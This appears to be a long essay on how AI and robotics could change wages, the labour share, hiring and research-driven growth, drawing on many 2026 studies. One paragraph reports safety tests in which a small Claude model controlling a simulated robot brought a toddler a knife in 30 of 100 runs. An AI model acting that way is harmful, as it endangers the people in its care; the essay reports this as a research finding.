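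### The horses

In Ricardo's example, a farmer fed horses with what used to feed fifty men. In the United States a century later, tractors, lorries and cars replaced horses, and the country lost most of its horses between the First World War and 1960.

Horses always had a comparative advantage in some task, and their work was always worth something. But on most farms the value of that work fell below the cost of feeding and stabling them, so farmers sold their horses and breeders produced fewer.

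Horses lost their living because the drivers and land they needed became more valuable elsewhere, which is how Barnett expects people to lose theirs. Restrepo's proof would seem to protect horses, since in a zone without tractors a horse could have pulled as much as ever. But it would still have needed a driver, who could now haul far more with a lorry, and land for oats, which could now grow food for people. The example of horses disproves the claim that anyone who can still do useful work in a growing economy must earn enough to live on.

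The decline of working horses does not prove that people will go the same way. The best reply to the comparison is that horses owned no land, held no shares in tractor companies and could not vote. Their owners also controlled how many of them there were, so the horse population shrank to fit demand, whereas people would still be there and need an income. The more usual reply is that horses had little to sell but muscle, while people can learn other jobs. That is true of every machine invented so far, but AGI by definition could do the other jobs too.

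Most American horses today are kept for riding, racing and company. Their owners want a horse in particular, so better tractors don't affect their demand for horses.

### Two thresholds on the way

Long before full automation, AI can replace some work as an imperfect substitute for people. James Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, calculates when this would lower wages and the labour share. In his model, AI capital and labour combine through a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, and the result then combines with ordinary physical capital. The labour share falls if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1. But the wage falls only if the elasticity is above 1 divided by physical capital's share of production, which is about 3 when that share is 0.33.

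The thresholds differ because more AI affects the wage in two ways. It raises output per worker, which pushes the wage up, and it takes over tasks, which lowers labour's share of output. When the elasticity is between 1 and 3, output grows faster than labour's share shrinks, so the wage rises. At an elasticity of 2, Yango's main case, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, while labour's share falls by 1.03 percent.

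In the simpler formula with one kind of capital, extra capital could never lower the wage. Here, extra AI can lower it because Yango holds physical capital and working hours fixed while AI expands, much as in the first row of Barnett's table. If buildings and equipment grew as fast as AI, the wage would not fall, even at values above 3.

Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible because the highest estimates for ordinary capital are only about 1.3. But those estimates come from machines that needed operators, and he acknowledges that there are few direct estimates for AI. Under full automation, AI would be close to a perfect substitute for labour, with an elasticity far above 3. If the elasticity rises as AI improves, wages could rise for years while the labour share falls, and then fall too, so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers were safe.

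Average pay could also hide a fall in total income from work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as at least one task still needs a human. Near full automation, fewer jobs meet that condition, so total income from work can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

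### Tasks that stay hard

Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what happens if a few tasks stay out of reach. They treat tasks as weak links. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but one task is a poor substitute for another, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.3. For example, a bakery with unlimited free dough and one delivery driver can still sell only as much as the driver can carry.

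They give a formula for the gain from making some tasks completely free:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for about a third of GDP. An unlimited free supply of it would raise GDP by only 19 percent (they report 18). Making 95 percent of all tasks free would multiply output by 3.6, after which growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the other 5 percent.

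History gives this some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Weak links limit growth but benefit workers. If people must always do some essential tasks, machines become so plentiful everywhere else that capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and labour receives everything. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. The division of income therefore depends on whether machines can do the last few percent of tasks. These results assume, as Jones and Tonetti's model does, that displaced workers can move into whatever work remains, but a redundant accountant,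 for example, may lack the skills to work in a kindergarten.

Growth figures might not show whether the economy is heading toward full automation. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at their historical pace, the paths with and without full automation look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its earlier trend. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The measurements behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic."

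In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that their model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, although inventors would have a strong incentive to concentrate on the bottlenecks. He adds that AI is starting to resemble a digital worker in software engineering, and that a growing supply of such workers could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

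Coey is right about the incentives, which also drive compute into every bottleneck in Restrepo's model. But a high price for deliveries encourages people to invent a delivery robot without ensuring that they succeed. Jones and Tonetti have shown that wages would be very different under *nearly* full automation than under full automation. They haven't shown that any particular task will stay human, and they expect their examples, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, to do so for "at least several decades."

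### Buyers who want a person

Some work may stay human because customers insist that a person do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas (2026) expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and craftspeople. Their personal involvement is part of what customers pay for. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because people could eat only so much and spent their rising incomes on other things.

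Rich households already spend this way. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive added 44 percent to its value if a person had made it, but only 21 percent if AI had. This is good evidence that people see AI's work as endlessly reproducible, but weaker evidence that they would pay for human nurses year after year.

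Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a machine's lack of "human touch." He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from superhuman medical care because it lacked a human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but it fails for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes because they are human, so it is hard to say how much compute could replace one. They add that the economy could still keep growing, since growth doesn't require more athletes.

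Wages depend on how spending on human service changes as people get richer. If rich people want a fixed amount of it, it is supplementary work and the pay stagnates. If they spend a fixed *share* of their income on it and won't accept a machine instead, it becomes a bottleneck that compute can't relieve, and pay grows with the economy. In Restrepo's example, when compute is at 100, its owners receive 100 and workers receive 1. If the owners spent a tenth of their income on human service, workers would receive about 10. Imas predicts something similar. He accepts that the labour share may shrink, but doesn't accept that it will reach zero.

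This is probably the best reason to think that wages could keep growing after full automation, but it would still leave workers in a weaker position than the bakery's employees. The bakery's owner could not earn anything from her ovens without bakers, whereas an owner of compute who likes human waiters would keep his income if they all walked out and lose only the pleasure of being served by people.

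### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's limit also requires an enormous amount of compute. He puts the peak capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10^18 as the total for all human brains combined, a figure that would already make people economically negligible. Brain capacity may be a poor guide to the compute needed, because a program can do a job without imitating the brain of the person who used to do it.

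Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips designed for parallel computing, such as those that run AI, have done better, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision which found that for many tasks, employing people would remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

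Thompson and colleagues suggested that some abilities might require vastly more compute, noting that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16 percent, against a human average of 62. Later models have scored far above 16 percent, which weakens this example. Thompson and colleagues also say that better algorithms can make up for slower chips, and cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute.

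How workers would experience the change also depends on whether chips or algorithms limit automation. If AI can do the work but compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. Total wages rise throughout, although people in a given trade may earn less for a while as they move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, each breakthrough lets firms automate a task immediately. Delivery drivers, for example, might earn very high wages while driving was the one bottleneck that machines couldn't handle. As soon as a program could drive, their pay would drop to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

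## How much work robots and AI can take over in 2026

Programs can already drive on at least some roads, but most delivery drivers have kept their jobs. To replace a driver, an owner needs a machine that can do his work and costs no more than he does. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates how much American work meets each condition.

### What robots can do, and what they cost

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, counts as a robot any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) describes the method in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. The researchers divided about 900 occupations into 19,000 tasks and weighted each task by the time it takes and the number of people who do it. They then graded the settings in which existing robots could do each task. Some robots can work only in a place built around them, such as an assembly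 line. Others can work in a reasonably orderly place, such as a warehouse, and a few can work in a place as unpredictable as a street.

The investor Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, adds that about two-thirds of the work robots can do is in places built for robots.

| Kind of work | Share of US working time |
|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 46% |
| Physical tasks that robots can do in at least some settings | 34% |
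| The part of that 34% in places built for robots | about 23% |
| Tasks that robots do more cheaply than people | 0.3% |

Robots can do about three-quarters of physical work, but hardly any of it at a competitive price. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) includes installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision in the cost, along with the machine itself, for the amount of work that one person does in a year. Robots compare well on cost in packing, because they can do 97 percent of the tasks involved. In welding, a robot can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result, and automating all of that costs about five times as much as employing the welder.

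An owner depends on workers she cannot replace *on similar terms*, so the 0.3 percent is a better measure of dependence than the 34 percent. The 34 percent also matters, because even a robot that costs five times a welder's wage limits what welders could demand. That limit is too high to affect them now, but it falls as robots get cheaper.

These figures are based on Claude's judgments of the tasks, the hours, the robots' abilities and the costs, not on measurements in workplaces. Where the researchers had no example of a robot doing a task, they sometimes inferred the answer from a similar one. I would not rely on a difference like that between 0.3 percent and 1 percent, but even large errors would not close a hundredfold gap between what robots can do and what they can do cheaply.

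A second index, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), is based on the abilities each occupation requires. It ranks construction, farming, transport and production jobs highest. Like the first, it does not measure where robots are already installed or worth buying. In both indices, the workers most exposed to robots differ from those most exposed to chatbots. Anthropic finds that the workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment also fell further in the more exposed jobs, but this correlation cannot separate the effect of robots from that of other causes, such as foreign competition.

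### Forty years, or fourteen

Anthropic's best-known projection is that robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10 percent of work. This depends almost entirely on the assumption that robot prices will keep falling by about 3 percent a year. Costs would have to fall by about 70 percent to reach the 10 percent mark, and after 40 years at that rate they would be 0.97^40, or about 30 percent, of their original level.

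| Yearly fall in cost | Years until costs are 70% lower |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 6% | 19 |
| 12% | 9 |

Palihapitiya reports that in Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as fast as before and robots reach 10 percent around 2040. That date implies that costs fall about 8 percent a year on average, so the faster pace presumably builds up gradually.

Progress would look slow at first in any of these cases. A 20 percent fall in prices, which takes about seven years at the old rate, raises the share of work that robots do more cheaply than people only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Most of the increase comes later, when costs drop below the wages of many jobs at once. A low share in the early 2030s would therefore be poor evidence that it will stay low.

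The projection also holds wages fixed. If wages rose by 1 percent a year while robot costs fell by 3 percent, the same gap would close in about 30 years. If robots pushed down the pay of the people they competed with, the gap would take longer to close.

Costs will probably fall faster than before. Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so better software can lower it even if the robot's price stays the same, by making the robot work faster or need less supervision. The robot maker Figure says that training its robot on videos of people raised the share of tasks it finished in unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 percent. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model not built for robots, handled objects better than the best specialised models. The 40-year figure applies if AI does no more for robots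 than earlier technology did, which already looks unlikely.

Past forecasts are a reason to be cautious about expecting robots soon. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, and found that forecasters usually said about a decade. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years off. In 2005 South Korea's information minister promised a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

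The researchers tested Claude models on everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so the real rate would be lower, but an employer who must pay someone to watch the robot still needs people.

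### Humanoids in warehouses

Most predictions of robots that can do any physical job involve humanoids, because workplaces already suit the human body. On 21 October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million a year. Palihapitiya calculates that such a line would take under three days to match 2025 world sales of full-size humanoids, which puts those sales below about 8,200. A line's designed capacity is weak evidence of how many robots it will make, or whether anyone will find them useful. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, judges that humanoids are "mostly still performing" and that the automation that affects payrolls consists of wheeled machines, mechanical arms and software.

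Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, offers better evidence because it has had to publish its accounts. Its robot Digit, which has birdlike legs and grippers for hands, picks up and moves heavy bins and totes (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers including the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian factories. But *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) reports from the company's filing that it sold only $1.78 million of goods and services in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140.2 million.

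The filing also weakens Agility's claim to more than $300 million in orders. According to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), the $300 million order comes from a customer that already has ties to Agility. The customer will receive rights to buy Agility shares if it orders at least 1,000 robots. Companies with such ties also accounted for nearly two-thirds of Agility's 2025 sales. The order is for the next model, Digit 5, which will first reach customers in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026).

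Estimates of a humanoid's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35, and Minevich explains most of the difference. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers electricity, software and maintenance but not the robot itself. Agility expects its next robot to cost about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year, and compares it with a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. The cost of replacing a worker also depends on how much the robot gets done, and the bank JPMorgan estimates that matching one person takes about two humanoids.

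| Hours worked per year | Cost per robot-hour | Cost of replacing one hour of human work, at two robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $80 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $40 |
| 7,300 (20 hours every day) | $11 | $22 |

On these figures, a pair of robots is cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour only if both robots work about 15 hours a day, every day of the year. Large warehouses that run around the clock might use them that much, but the bakery could not, because it has only one shift and five employees.

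Digit's results so far suggest that counting two robots as equal to one person may be too generous. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, looks at a GXO warehouse in Georgia where Digit moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months. That is fewer than 200 a day, roughly what one person can move in a shift. Agility rents Digit out for about $8,500 a month, or $14 an hour if it works 20 hours a day. If it does a fifth of a person's work in that time, each tote costs 2.3 times as much to move as it would by hand. The daily average may include idle days and a slow start, so a Digit in full use could do better. But people still seem to move totes more cheaply, even though this is about as easy as humanoid jobs get.

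Robots built for one job have done much better commercially. Palihapitiya puts the 2025 revenue of Intuitive, which makes surgical robots, at about $10 billion. Surgeons operate these machines, so hospitals that buy them need surgeons as much as ever. Amazon says its next-generation robotic warehouse will need 30 percent more people in some roles. Robot sales are therefore a poor measure of how many workers owners can replace.

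### What language models could do, and what people use them for

Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of American working time goes to tasks exposed to robots or large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The rest is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. A task counts as exposed to a language model if the model could speed it up, even if a person still has to do part of it, so the figure doesn't measure how much work machines could take over.

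Language models are cheap to run, so cost limits their use less than it limits the use of robots. In another report from earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while the observed use of Claude covered 33 percent. The Decoder lists the reasons given for the gap, including the models' own limits, legal restrictions, and the need for particular software and for a person to check the result. For instance, a language model could help to authorise repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Newer models will have removed some of these obstacles. But a law that requires a pharmacist or doctor to approve prescriptions would keep owners dependent on those professionals, however good the models become.

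### The labour share

American businesses paid 52.8 percent of their income for work in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The timing of the decline fits AI badly, though it looks like what economists expect from automation. The share fell from roughly 63 percent in 2001 to roughly 57 percent by the mid-2010s, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so more than half of the fall came before language models were of much use.

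Older kinds of automation and foreign trade may have contributed to the decline in the labour share. Alexander notes that American manufacturing employment fell from about 19.6 million in 1979 to 11.5 million by 2010, and that economists blame automation, rising productivity and competition from China. AI may have added to the decline since 2022, but the labour share also moves with ordinary changes in profits, and we cannot separate the effect of AI from those changes using a national total.

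The labour share measures how much owners depend on workers only in an economy like the one Restrepo describes, where machines can already do everything. A labour share of 52.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that owners are about half as dependent on workers as they could be.

### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

If AI has begun to replace people, the effect should appear first in hiring, because leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing someone. Three studies from 2026 looked for this effect in different ways. In the United States, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the title of their August paper begins "No Widespread Displacement".

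The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Both can be true because cuts in hiring reduce headcount slowly. Suppose a tenth of a firm's staff leave every year and the firm normally replaces them all. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, its headcount falls by only 2 percent in the first year.

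Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but also in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that the labour market was weak in general. A fall in hiring in exposed jobs is therefore little evidence of AI's effect without a comparison to other jobs. The other two studies both found a difference between exposed jobs and others, so the Canadian finding does not refute them. AI may also have affected the three countries differently.

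Even if AI caused the whole American gap, that would show only that firms need fewer beginners, not that they can do without experienced staff. Today's beginners would normally become the experienced staff of the 2030s. A firm that stops training them is betting that AI will be able to do the senior jobs by then, or that another firm will do the training.

Owners could also gain from AI without dismissing anyone, if the threat of replacement let them pay workers less. Edlich and Slok (2026) report something like this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from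 AI by holding down wages.

The details make that conclusion less convincing. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, but there was no significant effect for top earners, many of whom do the kind of computer work AI does best. Low-paid workers had also won unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so their wage growth might have slowed after 2023 even without AI.

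## New ideas: from numbers of people to amounts of computing

Owners have needed people for their ideas as well as their work. If the bakery's owner wants a second oven, she has to pay for it. But if someone works out how to bake with half the fuel, every bakery in the world can use the method, and inventing it costs no more for a million bakeries than for one.

Economists call this property of ideas *nonrivalry*. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* and on the *total* stock of ideas. When the population grows, more people have to share the existing capital, but if a few of them are inventive, everyone gains from their ideas.

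As a group, however, inventors have little bargaining power. The bakery's owner profits from the ideas of people she has never met, many of them abroad or dead, and they cannot take back a method once it is widely known. In Emerson's terms, she depends on a large group that could hardly form a coalition. Still, this dependence did give the powerful a reason to want many people in the world, and to want some of them educated.

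### A million years of population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested whether larger populations produce more new technology. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed that for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than people's incomes. Together, these assumptions imply that larger populations should grow faster. If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the population would have grown at the same rate in every era.

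| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The population's growth rate rose with its size until the 1960s. Kremer attributes the later slowdown to rising incomes, which led people to have fewer children. The early population figures are little better than guesses, but growth was so slow then that even large errors would not change the pattern. A more serious problem is that anything else that sped up over the same period could explain the pattern equally well.

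His other test avoids this problem. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the tiny Flinders Island nearby. If people had spread evenly over the land, the larger regions began with more potential inventors. By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

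Kremer also used the model to predict how densely people would live in each region, after fitting it to the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and Kremer admitted that the calculation required "heroic assumptions". Five regions are also a very small sample. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would help its people even if the number of people did not matter.

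Individual countries fit the theory worse. In 1800, on the estimates Kremer used, China had 330 million people and Europe 180 million, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Kremer replied that poverty may make people less inventive, that political and economic institutions matter more than population size over a few centuries, and that countries can use one another's inventions. Belgium was richer than Zaire because it made better use of technology from everywhere, not because more Belgians were inventing things. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test on anything smaller than an isolated continent. Kremer's evidence shows that larger populations probably helped invention over thousands of years, but it doesn't show that a populous country will be inventive.

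### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

By the 1990s, economists had models in which more researchers meant faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the history of the industrial countries contradicted this prediction. He proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, rather than how large it is. In the notation of his later review, and leaving out a constant, the formula is:

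growth rate of ideas = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people. If λ (lambda) is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Growth can stay constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives the long-run rate:

growth rate of ideas = λn/β

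Here *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. It can exceed population growth while a growing share of people go into research, but not forever. Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth* because research within the economy produces the growth, but population growth, which the model takes as given, sets its long-run pace.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and the stock of ideas starts out growing by 1 percent a year. Once the stock has doubled, maintaining that rate takes 2³, or eight, times as many researchers.

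| | Researchers grow 3% a year | Researchers stay constant | Researchers shrink 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers after 70 years (start = 1) | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stock of ideas after 70 years (start = 1) | 2.0 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Growth of ideas by then | 1% | 0.32% | 0.20% |
| Researchers after 140 years | 64 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stock of ideas after 140 years | 4.0 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Growth of ideas by then | 1% | 0.19% | 0.08% |

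If the number of researchers stays constant, they keep making discoveries, but growth slows toward zero. If their number shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas never passes 1.59 times its starting level.

The value of 3 for β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results in many industries. In its best-known case, computer chips, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, β for chips is only about 0.2, because the density of transistors grew by 35 percent a year over that period. For maize and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7.

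Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. The link between patents and higher productivity was about as strong as before, but firms' growth unrelated to patents had declined. These findings and those of Bloom and colleagues can both be true, because Bloom and colleagues compared research with productivity, while Fort and colleagues compared it with patents, which may cover smaller ideas than they used to. If Fort and colleagues are right that something other than research is holding growth back, extra researchers would achieve more than a β of 3 implies.

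American income per person has grown 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. He attributes 0.5 points to more schooling, 0.7 to a larger share of people in research, 0.3 to better use of talent and other resources, and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. But people can't spend ever more of their lives at school, and not everyone can be a researcher. In his model, once these other sources run out, income per person grows only by the 0.3 percent a year that comes from population growth.

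Even that requires a growing population. In the late 2010s, women in high-income countries were having about 1.7 children each, and those in Italy and Spain 1.3. Keeping a population steady takes slightly more than two. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calculates that if population fell by 1 percent a year, income per person would level off at 60 to 90 percent above today's, while the population shrank towards zero. Even in the older kind of model, where ideas don't get harder to find, income per person would stop rising at 2.7 times its present level. He does not offer this as a forecast. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, so it could train many more for decades even as the population shrank. He also names AI as a possible way to avoid this outcome.

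### When compute does the research

Restrepo extends his model of full automation to science by treating research like any other work. Ideas still get harder to find. But the total amount of research is now human research plus whatever compute can do, so a fall in the number of scientists matters less and less as compute grows. In the long run, the growth rates are:

growth of technology = growth of compute ÷ β
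growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 3 and compute grows by 6 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year and output grows by 8 percent, even if the population shrinks. Output grows faster than compute because there is more compute each year and each unit of it produces more. The formula has the same form as Jones's, with compute in place of people.

Restrepo finds no explosion of growth, because in his model that would require an explosion of compute, and he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. His result is therefore little evidence about whether an explosion is possible.

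Compute comes from chip factories and power stations, and better technology makes these more productive too. Suppose owners spend a fixed share of output on new compute, enough at first to expand the stock by 10 percent a year. In Restrepo's equations, once technology has doubled, each unit of compute produces twice as much output, so the same share expands the stock by 20 percent a year. The extra compute speeds up research, so technology doubles again sooner. Jones finds that if machines do every task in both research and production, income in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, something would prevent this. Jones suggests there may be a best possible technology, after which the economy could grow only by building more machines.

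Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. If AI researchers instead kept finding programs that did the same research with half the compute, each such program would be like doubling the number of chips without building a factory. This is the quickest way AI research could speed itself up, though testing new programs also takes compute.

Growth could explode before machines do everything. Jones gives a formula for the case where machines do a share *m* of research tasks and people still produce all the goods, with population growing at rate *n*:

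growth rate of ideas = n/(β − m)

With population growth of 1 percent a year:

| Share of research tasks that machines do | β = 2/3 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| One third | 3% | 0.38% |
| Half | 6% | 0.40% |
| Two thirds | explodes | 0.43% |
| All | explodes | 0.50% |

Jones uses two-thirds as an illustration. At a β of 3, the estimate for the whole economy, even fully automating research raises growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent if people still have to make everything else, including the machines. Explosive growth then requires machines that can also build machines, but robots can still do very little physical work at a competitive price. Self-improvement could start earliest in computing, because β for chips is low and researchers use chips in their own work.

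Jones adds a historical objection to his own model. Computers, lasers and DNA sequencers have been automating parts of research for a century without speeding up American growth, though growth might have slowed without them. Weak links may have limited research, just as they limit production.

Once machines can do all the research, progress no longer requires a large population, whether or not growth becomes explosive. Restrepo's argument for this assumes only that compute keeps growing, so the conclusion is more secure than any forecast of explosive growth.

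### AI as a researcher in late 2026

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where it has solved major open problems. These solutions came after a sharp increase in the amount of computing that could do mathematics, without a similar increase in the number of mathematicians.

In the leading AI laboratories, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Much of the testing in AI research happens on computers, so AI can do that too.

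Mathematics is unusually easy to automate because a program can check a proof, but someone has to test a drug on patients to establish that it works. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), who surveyed 637 scientists, place the bottleneck in testing and checking.

Suppose AI saved every scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week, and they spent all of that time on more research. That would be like having a fifth more scientists. At a β of 3, a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise productivity by 6 or 7 percent, and then no further. That gain is worth having but far from what Restrepo describes, and it would be smaller if the extra hypotheses waited in a queue.

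Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Many scientists are still learning to use AI tools. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a survey that found 58 percent of researchers used AI in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent thought they had adequate training.

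AI may also lead researchers to work on the same problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI increased individual scientists' influence but narrowed the focus of science as a whole. Such crowding would lower λ in Jones's formula. It could be worse when AIs do the research, since a thousand copies of one model may try the same things.

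People still choose most of the problems, direct the AI agents, run physical experiments and judge whether the results mean anything. They also volunteer for drug trials, and regulators decide whether to approve the drugs. Directing research may take very few people if each can direct many agents. Laboratory work takes more people, but robots could do much of it if they became cheap enough. Drug trials will need human volunteers for longer, perhaps until simulations can replace them.

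The specialists who do this work may become more valuable for a while, like delivery drivers when driving is the last task machines can't do. A laboratory that depends on fifty of them has good reason to pay them well. But it has much less reason to care whether its country has 5 million people or 500 million, because it no longer needs a large population to find the next fifty.

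## Soldiers, police and the military value of a population

In 1914, a European general staff cared a great deal about the size of its country's population, because it measured a country's strength partly by its number of young men. Population size might not matter to the work of an automated laboratory.

### From the mass levy to the railway

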